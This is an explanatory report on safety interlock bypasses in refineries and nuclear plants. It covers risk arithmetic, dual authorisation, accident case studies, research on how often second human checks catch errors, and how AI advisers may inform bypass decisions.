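# Dual authorisation and decision logs for safety interlocks when an AI system advises the operator

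## What a safety interlock does, and why people bypass it

A safety interlock is a device or piece of logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a safety condition is not met. For example, an interlock stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. Refineries, chemical works and power stations depend on interlocks to keep a fault from causing a fire or an explosion. Staff at these plants sometimes have to disable an interlock for a few hours while the plant keeps running. Deliberately disabling an interlock for a limited time is called a bypass.

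Somebody has to decide whether to allow each bypass. Some sites require dual authorisation, which means two authorised people must each approve an action before it proceeds. Plants have begun to buy AI systems that search their records, diagnose alarms and recommend what to do, so the people who approve a bypass may be acting on an AI system's advice. If the bypass goes wrong, a manager, a regulator or a court will want to know who decided and why. In this report, accountability means having to answer for a decision.

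### A furnace and its trip

In a refinery furnace, gas burners heat metal tubes from outside, and the oil flowing through the tubes carries the heat away. If the flow drops while the burners stay lit, the tubes overheat and can split, spilling oil into the fire. Designers fit an interlock to prevent this. A meter measures the flow, and if the reading falls below a set minimum, a dedicated computer closes the fuel valve without anyone's approval and the burners go out. Operators call this a trip.

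The meter, the computer and the valve form a safety instrumented system (SIS), the sensors, logic and valves that carry out a plant's automatic safety functions. An SIS is separate from normal control because a fault in normal control may be what cut the flow. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, wants control and safety functions kept independent wherever reasonably practicable, and its *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* extends that even to the least demanding safety functions. The main standard for these systems in the process industries is IEC 61511. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016), a safety engineer's guide to the second edition, explains that a plant may credit its ordinary control system with cutting a risk by a factor of ten at most, unless that system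 also meets the standard.

An SIS rarely has to act, but it must work when the flow falls. Engineers call such an event a demand, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the SIS fails to act when one occurs. At a probability of 0.005, the furnace interlock would fail to act on one demand in 200.

IEC 61511 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to how small their probability of failing on demand has to be. The scale starts at 0.1, and a function with a lower probability cuts the risk more than tenfold and counts as a safety instrumented function, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below, so 0.005 falls in SIL 2. Few plants should want SIL 4, and Derbyshire notes that the standard's second edition adds advice on how to avoid needing it.

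### Three reasons for a bypass

Testing is the most routine reason for a bypass. A failed interlock looks the same as a working one until something triggers it, so technicians test it at intervals. If hidden failures arise at a rate of λ per year, and technicians find and repair them all at a test every T years, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2. With λ at 0.01 and a yearly test, that gives the 0.005 above. Each test sends the computer a false low-flow signal, which puts the furnace out unless the technicians first block the signal to the fuel valve.

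People also bypass interlocks because of faulty sensors. If a meter reads low while the oil is flowing normally, the interlock will shut down a healthy furnace, perhaps repeatedly, and every shutdown and relighting carries its own dangers. The obvious remedy is to bypass the interlock until someone can replace the meter. But a false low reading looks the same on the screen as a true one, so the person requesting the bypass could be wrong that the oil is flowing.

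An interlock that is working correctly may still obstruct start-up, because designers choose its limits for normal running. Operators bringing a furnace up from cold may want a small flame while the oil is circulating at a fraction of its usual rate, and an interlock set for full flow prevents that.

Plants can reduce some of this by fitting three meters and tripping when any two read low. Technicians can then take one out of service while the other two keep working. Many bypasses disable only part of an interlock in this way. The calculation below assumes that the whole function is lost, so it overstates their effect.

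### What IEC 61511 requires

The second edition added two clauses on bypasses, both of which Derbyshire quotes. Clause 11.8.4 requires the plant to define the longest time the SIS may stay in bypass for repair or testing while the process keeps running. Clause 11.8.5 requires the plant to provide compensating measures during that time, which are precautions that stand in for the bypassed interlock. In the furnace case, the compensating measure is a person who watches a second flow gauge and can shut the fuel valve by hand.

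The standard also allows a plant to keep running in bypass only if a hazard analysis has established that a person watching the gauge provides enough protection. It calls for the plant to control who can set a bypass, usually with a key or a password. HSE also expects plants to control access to the software functions of systems below SIL 1, even though most of IEC 61511 doesn't apply to them.

Other changes in the second edition suggest what had been going wrong. Reliability calculations often assume that a repair takes eight hours. Derbyshire thinks this can be far too optimistic, and a bypass may then stay on for a considerable time while the plant waits for a part. A new clause therefore requires plants to identify spare parts and keep them available. Another requires a procedure for postponing a test that is due. A third requires plants to review whether the assumptions in their hazard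 studies still hold, though Derbyshire points out that it is still an open question how often and at what stage they should do so.

### How much risk a bypass adds

For illustration, suppose the oil flow to the furnace fails once in ten years, or 0.1 demands a year, and the interlock has a probability of failure on demand of 0.005. Multiplying the two gives a hazard rate of 0.0005 a year, or one accident in 2,000 years.

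During a full bypass with no compensating measure, the probability of failure on demand is 1. Every demand becomes an accident, and each hour carries 200 times its usual risk. A bypass of t hours therefore adds

0.1 × (1 − 0.005) × t / 8,760

to the expected number of accidents, where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. Eight hours add about 0.00009, nearly a fifth of what the furnace would normally accumulate in a year. About 44 hours add as much risk as a whole normal year.

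A compensating measure lowers the calculated risk a good deal. If the person at the gauge misses one demand in ten, 0.1 replaces the 1 in the formula.

| Length of bypass | Added risk, no compensating measure | Share of a normal year's risk | Added risk, with a person who misses 1 demand in 10 | Share of a normal year's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.00009 | 18% | 0.000009 | 2% |
| 44 hours | 0.0005 | 100% | 0.00005 | 10% |
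| 1 week | 0.0019 | 380% | 0.00018 | 36% |

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, and it may be optimistic for someone watching a steady gauge at four in the morning. HSE's guidance on operator response deliberately does not specify what reliability to assign to a person, but it does set a threshold at the same figure. If a plant credits an alarm and the operator's response to it with more than a tenfold reduction in risk, it must treat the two together as a safety instrumented system. That system must then meet all the requirements of IEC 61511, which a person sent out with a radio for the afternoon would be very unlikely to do.

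By the same calculation, bypassing the interlock to test it is worth the risk. Skipping one annual test of the furnace interlock raises its average probability of failure over the following year from 0.005 to 0.015, which adds 0.001 to that year's risk. Even a slow, eight-hour test with no compensating measure adds only about an eleventh of that.

A rule that limits only the length of a single bypass doesn't limit the total time an interlock is bypassed. A plant that bypasses its interlock for eight hours once a month complies with an eight-hour limit, yet spends 96 hours a year unprotected. Without compensating measures, its yearly risk more than triples.

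The calculation's weakest assumption is that demands arrive at the same rate whether or not anyone has set a bypass. People bypass interlocks when something is out of the ordinary. If flow failures are ten times as frequent during start-up, a normal year's worth of risk accumulates in under four and a half hours instead of 44. The risk is even greater when someone sets a bypass because a meter appears faulty. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the meter is right and the oil really has stopped. A bypass with no compensating measure then immediately carries a risk of about 0.001, twice the total for a normal year, and a strict time limit barely helps. At one chance in a hundred, the risk is twenty years' worth. For this kind of bypass, getting the diagnosis right matters far more than keeping the bypass short, and vendors now sell AI systems to help with diagnosis.

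### Institute, West Virginia, 2008

On the evening of 28 August 2008, a 4,500-gallon pressure vessel exploded at the Bayer CropScience pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia. The unit was restarting after a long outage during which the company upgraded the control system and replaced the vessel. Control room staff noticed the pressure rising and sent two employees to find out why. Both were near the vessel when it burst. One died at the scene and the other 41 days later. The fire burned for more than four hours, and the county's emergency director advised over 40,000 people to stay indoors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) gives the fullest account.

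The Board's investigators traced the runaway reaction to departures from the written start-up procedures, including bypassing critical safety devices meant to prevent such a reaction. Safety News Alert's *Pressure on production factored into fatal explosion* calls the deliberate disabling of an interlock system a principal cause. It also describes a premature start, under pressure to resume production, before staff had finished the equipment checks, the safety review or the calibration of the computers.

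It is harder to settle how much of the accident was due to the bypass. The investigators also list poor training on the new control system, malfunctioning and missing equipment, misaligned valves, temporary changes that nobody had evaluated, and too little technical expertise in the control room. In a later summary, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board adds that nobody had reviewed and approved the unit's operating procedures before the restart. Several of these failings made a demand on the interlocks more likely, which raised the first number in the furnace example's multiplication. The bypass removed the protection against that demand, which set the second number to 1. Because both happened on the same night, a calculation based on ordinary running would have badly understated the danger. The bypass was also for a start-up, while the two clauses that Derbyshire quotes mention only repair and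 testing.

### What AI advisers do in plants now

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends, ranks or drafts but cannot itself change the interlock. AI is now close enough to industrial control systems that CISA, the US cyber-security agency, and partner agencies issued guidance on it in December 2025. Some of the best public evidence of what plants are buying comes from American nuclear power. That industry has its own regulator and rules, so the evidence is only a partial guide to the process industries.

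Vendors this year offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors and most accepted, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). Most of what they accepted is a better way to search documents. The most widely available product is NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, which the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched in August 2026 after a six-month pilot. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two tools. One answers plain-language questions from regulatory guides and industry standards, and the other looks for relevant past events by meaning instead of keyword. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) lists the same two. Both articles report that a third tool, for troubleshooting, is still in development, and neither mentions any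 connection to plant controls.

Someone preparing a bypass request could still find this useful. A search might turn up the last four times the same model of flow meter drifted, or an event at another station where the low reading was correct. At Diablo Canyon in California, which installed an earlier Atomic Canyon product, staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, a vice president of the plant's owner told The Markup (*For the first time artificial intelligence is being used*, 2025). In the same article, Trey Lauderdale, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, said there was "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant", adding "right now". He has since sounded firmer, and expects people to remain part of plant operation for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of the *Spectrum* article.

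Some of the AI in use does more than search documents. In July, Nuclearn (2026), a competitor, announced a product that combines sensor data with operator logs, work history and procedures to diagnose equipment problems and help staff tell nuisance alarms from real ones. The company says in its press release that several nuclear plants already use the product and respond to alarms faster as a result, but it gives no error rates. If the description is accurate, AI is already helping staff decide whether to believe an instrument, which is the question behind a faulty-sensor bypass. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* reports that Constellation and Southern Nuclear, two large reactor operators, have also worked with Blue Wave AI Labs on software that forecasts how close a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits. Burkett (2025), in *AI at work*, describes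 Southern Nuclear employees building their own AI agents for jobs that include judging the risk in maintenance work.

AI systems that advise operators on what to do next are mostly still planned or experimental. In August, Nuclearn (2026) announced a partnership with GSE Solutions, which makes plant simulators, and said its development plans include AI-assisted decision support for operators.

The experiment closest to a bypass decision took place at Texas A&M University. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small stand-in for a reactor, with three fluid loops, four electric heaters totalling 15.7 kilowatts, a motor-driven dummy control rod, and no nuclear fuel. The researchers connected it to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Each time the operator asked a question, the model also received the current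 sensor readings and forecasts from a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the rig. The model's instructions included the rig's temperature limits, 80°C for the coolant loops and 200°C for the heaters.

In the one exchange the paper prints in full, the operator asked about going from idle to a demand of 1.89 kilowatts of electricity. GPT-4o compared the readings with the forecast, recommended moving the control rod from fully inserted to about 66%, gave an expected heating power of about 5.33 kilowatts, and warned against overheating, excess pressure and sudden changes. This is sensible general guidance, but GPT-4o took the heating figure straight from the digital twin and gave it without a caveat. In this case, the twin's predictions were about 6.6% too high for heating power and 42% too low for electrical output.

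Lim and colleagues also describe the model's advice too favourably. They credit it with specifying 5% movements with 30-second pauses, but the printed reply tells the operator only to adjust the rod gradually. They report that the model spotted false sensor data, such as negative flow rates, which would be the most useful skill for a faulty-meter bypass. However, they don't say how often it succeeded or failed, and a negative flow rate is much easier to catch than a false reading that is low but plausible. They also didn't compare operators who had the advice with operators who did not. Newer models may well do better, but this experiment cannot show by how much.

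The rig's safety interlocks stayed in a separate industrial controller. The language model had no software tools to act with and could only write text on a dashboard, so it was an AI adviser in the strict sense. The design does include a return path for commands from the model to the rig, which a later version could use.

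## How a bypass request passes through an AI adviser and two signatories

A plant that requires two people to approve each bypass must decide what each person checks, in what order, and how much of the other's work each may see. An AI system can advise at several points in this process. The following example is invented and uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy.

### An invented example: the drifting transmitter

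Oil normally flows through a refinery furnace at 100 tonnes an hour, and the interlock cuts off the fuel if the measured flow drops below 70. The reading comes from a single flow transmitter, the instrument that turns the meter's measurement into an electrical signal. The reading has been falling by 1.5 tonnes an hour since ten in the morning, and at two the next morning it is 76. If it keeps falling at this rate, the furnace will trip at six.

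An AI adviser with access to the plant's sensor data concludes that the transmitter is drifting, meaning its reading is falling while the oil flow is unchanged. It recommends a four-hour bypass so that a technician can replace the transmitter. The site requires dual authorisation, first from the shift supervisor, who runs the unit overnight, and then from an instrument engineer on call at home.

The AI adviser could be wrong. A strainer slowly clogging upstream of the furnace would produce the same falling reading by actually reducing the oil flow. Fuel use helps to distinguish a clogged strainer from a faulty transmitter. The heat that the oil absorbs equals its flow times its heat capacity times its temperature rise, and the control system adjusts the burners to keep the outlet temperature steady. If the flow had really fallen by 24%, the burners would be using roughly 24% less fuel. If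 fuel use hasn't changed, the transmitter is probably at fault. This is a rough check, because the temperature of the incoming oil and the quality of the fuel also vary, but it doesn't depend on the suspect transmitter.

### From request to restoration

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The falling reading and the reason for wanting a bypass | A form that identifies one interlock and sets an end time | Check the form for gaps and mismatched equipment numbers |
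| AI advice | Sensor data, maintenance history, plant documents | A diagnosis and a recommendation | Diagnose the sensor, draft the risk assessment, propose compensating measures |
| First signature | The form, the advice, the supervisor's knowledge of the unit | Approval, refusal or a narrower request | Find evidence the supervisor asks for |
| Second signature | The form and the engineer's own checks | Approval or refusal | Find evidence the engineer asks for |
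| Activation | Both approvals, and an operator already at the second gauge | An interlock in bypass and a running clock | Compare the bypass on the system with the one on the form |
| Expiry | The end of the four hours | Restoration, or a fresh request for more time | Warn the shift in advance |
| Restoration | A new transmitter and a test result | A working interlock and a closed form | Compare the new reading with other data |

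If a request says "Flow transmitter drifting", everyone who reads the form afterwards starts from that conclusion. Wording such as "Flow reading down 24% in 16 hours, cause unknown" leaves the question open. The request may also be too broad, for instance if it bypasses the furnace's whole shutdown logic when bypassing one input would do. Software can easily catch a missing end time, but checking that the form is complete does not confirm that the oil is flowing.

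Most of the technical risk comes from the AI advice. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, describe the roles AI can take in preventing accidents at the Norwegian oil company Equinor, where all three work on safety. An AI system may shut down equipment on its own, monitor the condition of safety equipment, or support people in safety-critical tasks. The AI adviser in the example does the last two, since it judges whether a transmitter is healthy and helps two people decide what to do.

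Ringstad and colleagues, who propose a framework but don't test any system, warn that a model may perform poorly on unusual patterns because plants have plenty of data from normal operation and very little from real incidents. This matters for a bypass request because the AI adviser may have learned from dozens of drifting transmitters but no clogged strainers.

A more modest use of AI is to draft the paperwork. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, lists summarising plant data for operators and generating safety documents as possible uses of generative AI. A drafted risk assessment would save the supervisor some typing, but it could also repeat an outdated statement from an earlier bypass, which the supervisor would have to notice.

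A compensating measure can have a flaw that the plant's records don't show. Suppose the AI adviser proposes posting an operator at the second flow gauge. If that gauge and the transmitter connect to the meter through the same small pipes, a blockage there could make both readings wrong. The instrument list may not mention the shared pipework, but an engineer who has worked on it will probably remember it.

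The plant also needs to know which version of the model is advising it. NCC Group distinguishes models that finish training before deployment from models that keep learning in service. For a model that keeps learning, someone would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which NCC Group considers infeasible in most cases. A plant with a fixed model can at least test it on past faults, including strainer faults, before anyone relies on it.

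The supervisor signs first and adds what the sensors may not show, such as a pump the day shift swapped over or a change of feed. The supervisor is also responsible for the unit's output, and a trip at six would happen during this shift. That gives the supervisor a reason to accept a diagnosis that keeps the furnace running.

The engineer has no such stake in the night's production, but may be reading the request on a phone in bed. If the phone shows only the AI adviser's summary, the engineer can approve the bypass without checking anything about the furnace. Either signatory may also check less carefully because the other is checking too, an effect psychologists call social loafing.

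Different errors can happen when the bypass is activated. Two people may make a good decision about furnace A, but a technician may then bypass furnace B. If the bypass goes on before the operator has reached the second gauge, nothing protects the furnace until the operator gets there. If the technician can't find a spare transmitter until five, approvals given at three o'clock rest on old information, so the signatories should look at the furnace again before anyone sets the bypass.

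When the four hours run out, a timer can either restore the interlock automatically or only sound an alarm. Automatic restoration will trip the furnace if the technician has disconnected the old transmitter and not yet finished with the new one. An alarm avoids that, but the shift can silence it and keep running with the interlock bypassed. A sensible compromise is to sound the alarm half an hour early, which leaves time to finish the job or make a new request that both signatories must approve. They should examine the second request at least as sceptically as the first, since the repair has evidently not gone to plan.

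Restoration can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the technician sets the new transmitter's range wrongly, so it reads 20% high. The furnace runs normally and the screen shows an adequate flow. But when the true flow drops to 60 tonnes an hour, the transmitter reads 72 and the interlock does not act. Before the form is closed, someone should therefore confirm that the bypass is off, compare the transmitter's reading with a separate measurement, and test that the interlock still acts at 70 tonnes an hour.

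### Forms of dual authorisation

Some systems require two people to act at the same moment. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. This shows that two people were present and willing, but it doesn't require either of them to examine anything. So it would add little to the decision about the transmitter, where the danger is that both people make an honest mistake.

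The two approvals in the example come in sequence, so the engineer can take time over the evidence and doesn't have to be on site. The drawback is that the engineer usually sees the supervisor's answer before forming an opinion.

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories, has guidance on two ways of checking physical work. In independent verification, a second person checks the component after the first has finished, with time and distance between them. In concurrent dual verification, the verifier independently observes or confirms operations, positioning or calculations (DOE, 1993). Both people identify the right component separately and agree on the action, then the verifier watches the other person carry it out.

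Concurrent verification suits work where a mistake takes effect at once. An example in the guidance is fitting or removing a jumper, a temporary wire across a circuit, because a misplaced one could shut down critical equipment or set off a safety system. A jumper is also one of the simplest ways to bypass an interlock. If an engineer checks an hour later which furnace the technician bypassed, it may be too late to prevent harm from a mistake.

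A plant can use more than one form of dual authorisation for a single bypass. Sequential approvals suit the decision to bypass, because the signatories have evidence to weigh, while activating the bypass requires two people at the cabinet. After restoration, a separate check by someone who did not do the repair has the best chance of finding a badly set transmitter, because that person does not already believe the repair went well.

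### What independence requires

Two signatures count as two checks only if the second person could have reached a different answer and acted on it. That person needs separate authority, separate evidence and no knowledge of the first person's answer.

Separate authority means the engineer can refuse without asking the supervisor's permission or being penalised later. If the engineer reports to the supervisor, or both report to a manager whose bonus depends on throughput, the engineer may have a formal right to refuse but little freedom to use it.

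To get separate evidence, the engineer has to check the furnace's own data, for example by measuring the raw signal at the transmitter and looking up the fuel use, while the supervisor asks the operators what has changed on the unit. If the engineer reads the supervisor's summary instead, the engineer won't catch any errors in it. If both of them rely on the AI adviser's account of the data, neither will catch errors in that account.

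Keeping the first answer hidden is the hardest condition to meet, because the engineer knows from the request itself that somebody wants a bypass. The site can still have the engineer write down an answer to "Is at least 70 tonnes an hour of oil reaching the furnace, and how do you know?" before opening the rest of the form. The AI adviser's diagnosis should stay hidden until then too, because it is also a first answer.

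These conditions are easy to neglect. DOE's *Performance-Based Operations Assessment Overview* (2014), a handbook for the department's own reviewers, directs them to check whether independent verifications are "truly performed independently".

### Which rules require two people

In the process industries, the second signature is mostly company custom. The bypass clauses of IEC 61511 call for a time limit, compensating measures and control over who can set a bypass, and one authorised person with a key can satisfy them. The American process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to a plant. Those procedures must cover how long a change will last and who must authorise it, but the employer decides how many people must do so. Employers must also implement the procedures they write, so an inspector may be able to enforce a second signature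 that began as custom.

American nuclear power has a firmer rule. ANSI N18.7, a 1976 standard endorsed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), requires independent verification of temporary jumpers and altered trip settings at plants that have committed to follow it. The verifier checks that the jumper was fitted correctly, but one person may still decide to fit it. The DOE guidance is advisory on this point, and under the 2014 handbook concurrent verification should be done properly "when used".

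Some laws in other industries specify how many people must check a step. In American drug manufacturing, 21 CFR 211.101 requires one person to add each ingredient to a batch and a second to verify it, but one person is enough if automated equipment adds the ingredient. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act requires two people to check the output of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces in a crowd against a watch list. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This rule comes closest to a legal requirement for two people to check an AI system's advice, but it does not cover advice about a furnace.

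### Enforcement by the control system or by procedure

A control system can enforce dual authorisation by ignoring a bypass command until two people have approved it from separate accounts. Under a purely procedural rule, the two people sign a form, but the key switch or software command works with or without their signatures. The supervisor in the example could turn the key at two in the morning and collect the engineer's signature a few hours later. The form would look much the same as if both had signed first, and someone would have to compare its times with the control system's own record to see that the bypass came before the second signature.

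Technical enforcement has gaps too. Colleagues share passwords, or one of them leaves an access card in a drawer so that the night shift needn't wake anybody. The engineers who program an SIS also need a way to change its logic, which may not go through the approval screen. Even when everything works, the system can show only that two accounts approved the bypass before it began, not whether anybody looked at the fuel use.

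### Shell Polymers Monaca, 2025

On 4 June 2025 a furnace exploded at Shell's ethylene plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. The company had relied on people to follow rules although an engineered control was available. The published findings do not mention AI advice. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) released its final report on 16 September 2026, and *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* (gHale, 2026) summarises it in detail.

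The plant has seven furnaces that turn ethane into ethylene. Staff had isolated Furnace 5 for cleaning by closing two motor-operated valves in series on the line between the furnace and a downstream tower. Four other furnaces were still producing flammable gas. As staff brought Furnace 5 back into service, a process control engineer doing the task for the first time opened a valve by mistake. Once both valves were open, gas flowed backwards from the tower into the furnace, where pilot flames were burning, and it exploded six minutes after the mistaken command. Nobody was injured. CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) estimates the property damage at $95 million.

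Shell's own hazard analyses had identified this backflow as a potentially fatal explosion hazard. The company relied on 11 controls to prevent it, all administrative, so each worked only if people knew and followed the company's rules. *Inadequate safety and training led to 2025 blast at Shell’s ethane cracker* (Frazier, 2026) reports that the CSB found employees lacked adequate training and weren't aware of the safety protocols for the operation.

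The company that licensed the furnace design to Shell had provided engineered controls against backflow, which worked through a panel near the furnace. Shell had not set the panel up for reopening the two isolation valves. The trade magazine Chemical Processing also reports that the plant had not configured the available controls. The engineer instead used a logic screen in the SIS, which had no confirmation step and showed three valves with labels that differed only in the last digit.

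An unsigned blog post, Bureaucracy Times' *Eleven Safeguards, One Wrong Valve, and a $95 Million Explosion at Shell* (2026), adds details relevant to any rule about second checks. It says that when the engineer put the safety system into debug mode, the screen refreshed and jumped back to the top, near the wrong valve. An alarm went off as that valve began to move. Operators were expecting a valve to open, and the alarm's description was nearly identical to the correct one, so they only acknowledged it. The post also reports that Shell had completed essentially the same operation 19 times without an explosion. A blog post is weak evidence for details this specific, although they fit the CSB's findings about the screen.

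If the alarm account is right, other people did have a chance to catch the error, but they could hardly have known from what they saw which valve was moving. A second signature on the work order would have added a twelfth administrative control, but the screen would still have accepted the wrong command. Concurrent verification might have worked better if the second person had identified the valve from a drawing or at the furnace instead of from the same screen. The CSB recommended an engineered control that prevents backflow in every mode of operation. It also told Shell to look for other hazards that the plant addresses only with administrative controls, and to use a safer design or an engineered control wherever they could cause death, serious injury or substantial damage.

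Likewise, if the furnace had three transmitters instead of one, a single drifting transmitter would no longer force a choice between a shutdown and a full bypass.

### When there is no time for a second signature

Suppose the instrument engineer needs 50 minutes to drive in and 20 minutes to check the transmitter and the fuel use. The second signature then takes 70 minutes, leaving nearly three of the four hours before the furnace trips. If the reading were falling by 6 tonnes an hour instead, the furnace would trip after one hour, ten minutes before the engineer finished.

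That would be expensive, but the interlock stays active while everyone waits, so a late signature normally leads to the shutdown that the designers intended for a low reading. Urgency is therefore a poor reason to drop the second signatory for most bypasses.

The argument for a bypass is much stronger when following the rules would itself leave people in danger. In an emergency, the American regulation 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a reactor's operating company depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications, the binding limits on how the reactor runs. The action must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent alternative within the rules that would protect people adequately. Under paragraph (y), at least one licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. The company must then notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission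 as soon as practical, and always within an hour.

A running reactor must have a senior operator in the control room at all times, so paragraph (y) gives the decision to someone who is already there. A mandatory second approver could cause a fatal delay if that person could not be reached. But one person then decides alone under severe pressure, when a second opinion might be most valuable. The narrow conditions limit how often this happens and the one-hour report makes it hard to hide, though neither can correct a bad decision in time.

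A refinery could write a similar exception into its procedures. It might let the shift supervisor bypass an interlock alone to prevent injury, and have the instrument engineer review the decision within hours. The drifting transmitter would not qualify, because letting the furnace shut down protects people and is allowed. The procedure should state this explicitly, since an AI adviser's forecast at two in the morning that the furnace will trip at six could easily feel like an emergency.

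## How many errors a second human check catches

Suppose an AI adviser has mistaken a clogged strainer for a drifting transmitter, and the engineer and supervisor who must both sign would each miss the mistake one time in ten when working alone. If their misses are independent, both will sign for the wrong diagnosis one time in a hundred. In general, if each person independently misses an error with probability p, both miss it with probability p².

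Two colleagues at the same plant rarely make errors independently. A trend that looks like ordinary drift to the supervisor will probably look like drift to the engineer too, and the engineer may check less carefully knowing that the supervisor has already signed. Both effects make the engineer more likely to miss a mistake that the supervisor has missed.

### Formulas for dependent checkers

Analysts who estimate human error in nuclear plants often use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) to account for dependence between two actions. Swain and Guttmann (1980) sort this dependence into five levels in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. Yang and Park (2026) print the formula for each level in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. Here are the formulas applied to two checkers who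 would each miss one error in ten.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses what the first missed | Value at p = 0.1 | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

At high dependence, the second signature stops fewer than half of the errors that got past the first.

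All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)p, where a, the degree of dependence, is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. The second person is certain to repeat the miss in a fraction a of cases, and misses at the usual rate, p, in the rest. Under moderate dependence, an engineer who never missed anything alone would still repeat one in seven of the supervisor's misses. Training the engineer would not lower that figure, but separate evidence might.

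According to Yang and Park, the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of a and recommended revising them as data came in, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. In 2021 the NRC published a newer method, in which analysts work out how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. Yang and Park say the field still relies on the old equations.

One experiment tried to measure dependence between errors using student operators who were starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from 20% to 100%, always above the moderate level in the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the results are weak evidence about dependence between a supervisor and an engineer.

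### Two people monitoring the same automation

Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin produced much of the experimental evidence on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when sharing a task. Earlier research found more loafing when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when one person's work duplicates another's. All three conditions can easily arise when a second person signs off on a decision.

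*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) describes an experiment in which 36 people, 35 of them students, did three jobs in a simulated chemical control room. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant, and monitored an automated system that diagnosed reaction chambers and chose what to do about them. Fully checking a diagnosis required opening two readings. Some participants worked alone. Others were told that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the team's result would count. The session lasted about 48 minutes, with 144 diagnoses to check.

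People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner each checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, but the experiment was small, so a modest gain is still possible. Two independent people as diligent as the solo workers would have covered about 137, so loafing eliminated roughly half of what the second person could have added. Solo workers also checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with partners checked slightly less.

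The automation in that experiment never failed, so the researchers could count checks but not missed failures. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured missed failures in two experiments. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, so even the combined teams did no better than one person.

A loss of that size can cancel the benefit of a second check. If two people would each find 90% of failures alone, a 25% drop leaves each finding 67.5% and missing 32.5%. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, both miss 0.325², or about 10.6%, which is slightly worse than the 10% that one careful person would miss. Under THERP, the joint miss rate in this example can't exceed 10%, even with complete dependence, because the formula leaves the first person's performance unchanged. If only the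 second person slackens, the two together miss 3.25%, so the result depends heavily on whether the first signatory also relies on the second.

Cymek told another group of participants to expect feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. Expecting it was enough to make their monitoring and detection similar to those of people working alone, and the teams now outperformed individuals. A plant could try this by telling engineers that a colleague will later compare a sample of their written answers with the furnace data. The effect would probably fade if nobody followed up.

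Adding a third signatory is a less promising remedy. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan, who wrote about guards at nuclear sites. It shows that if each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, crews of two or three still outperform one person, but larger crews eventually do worse.

### Checks done one after the other

Two people usually approve a bypass one after the other, which affects who has a reason to check less. In 2022, Cymek and Manzey had people check the quality of chemicals while handling two other tasks. When the second checker could not see the first checker's ratings, neither person cut back on checking. When the second checker could see ratings from a highly reliable partner, the second checker cut back substantially, but the first did not. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports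 that pairs in both versions still found more defects than people working alone.

The partner's reliability seems to matter as much as their presence. Cymek describes an earlier experiment with documents, in which the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. In another experiment, people inspected ultrasound images of a copper part after a partner who had found only 66% of the flaws. Some had heard that this partner was highly experienced, but they found as many flaws as those who hadn't, evidently because they had noticed the partner's mistakes. By this reasoning, the engineer is most likely to miss a rare mistake when it comes from a supervisor whose requests are almost always sound.

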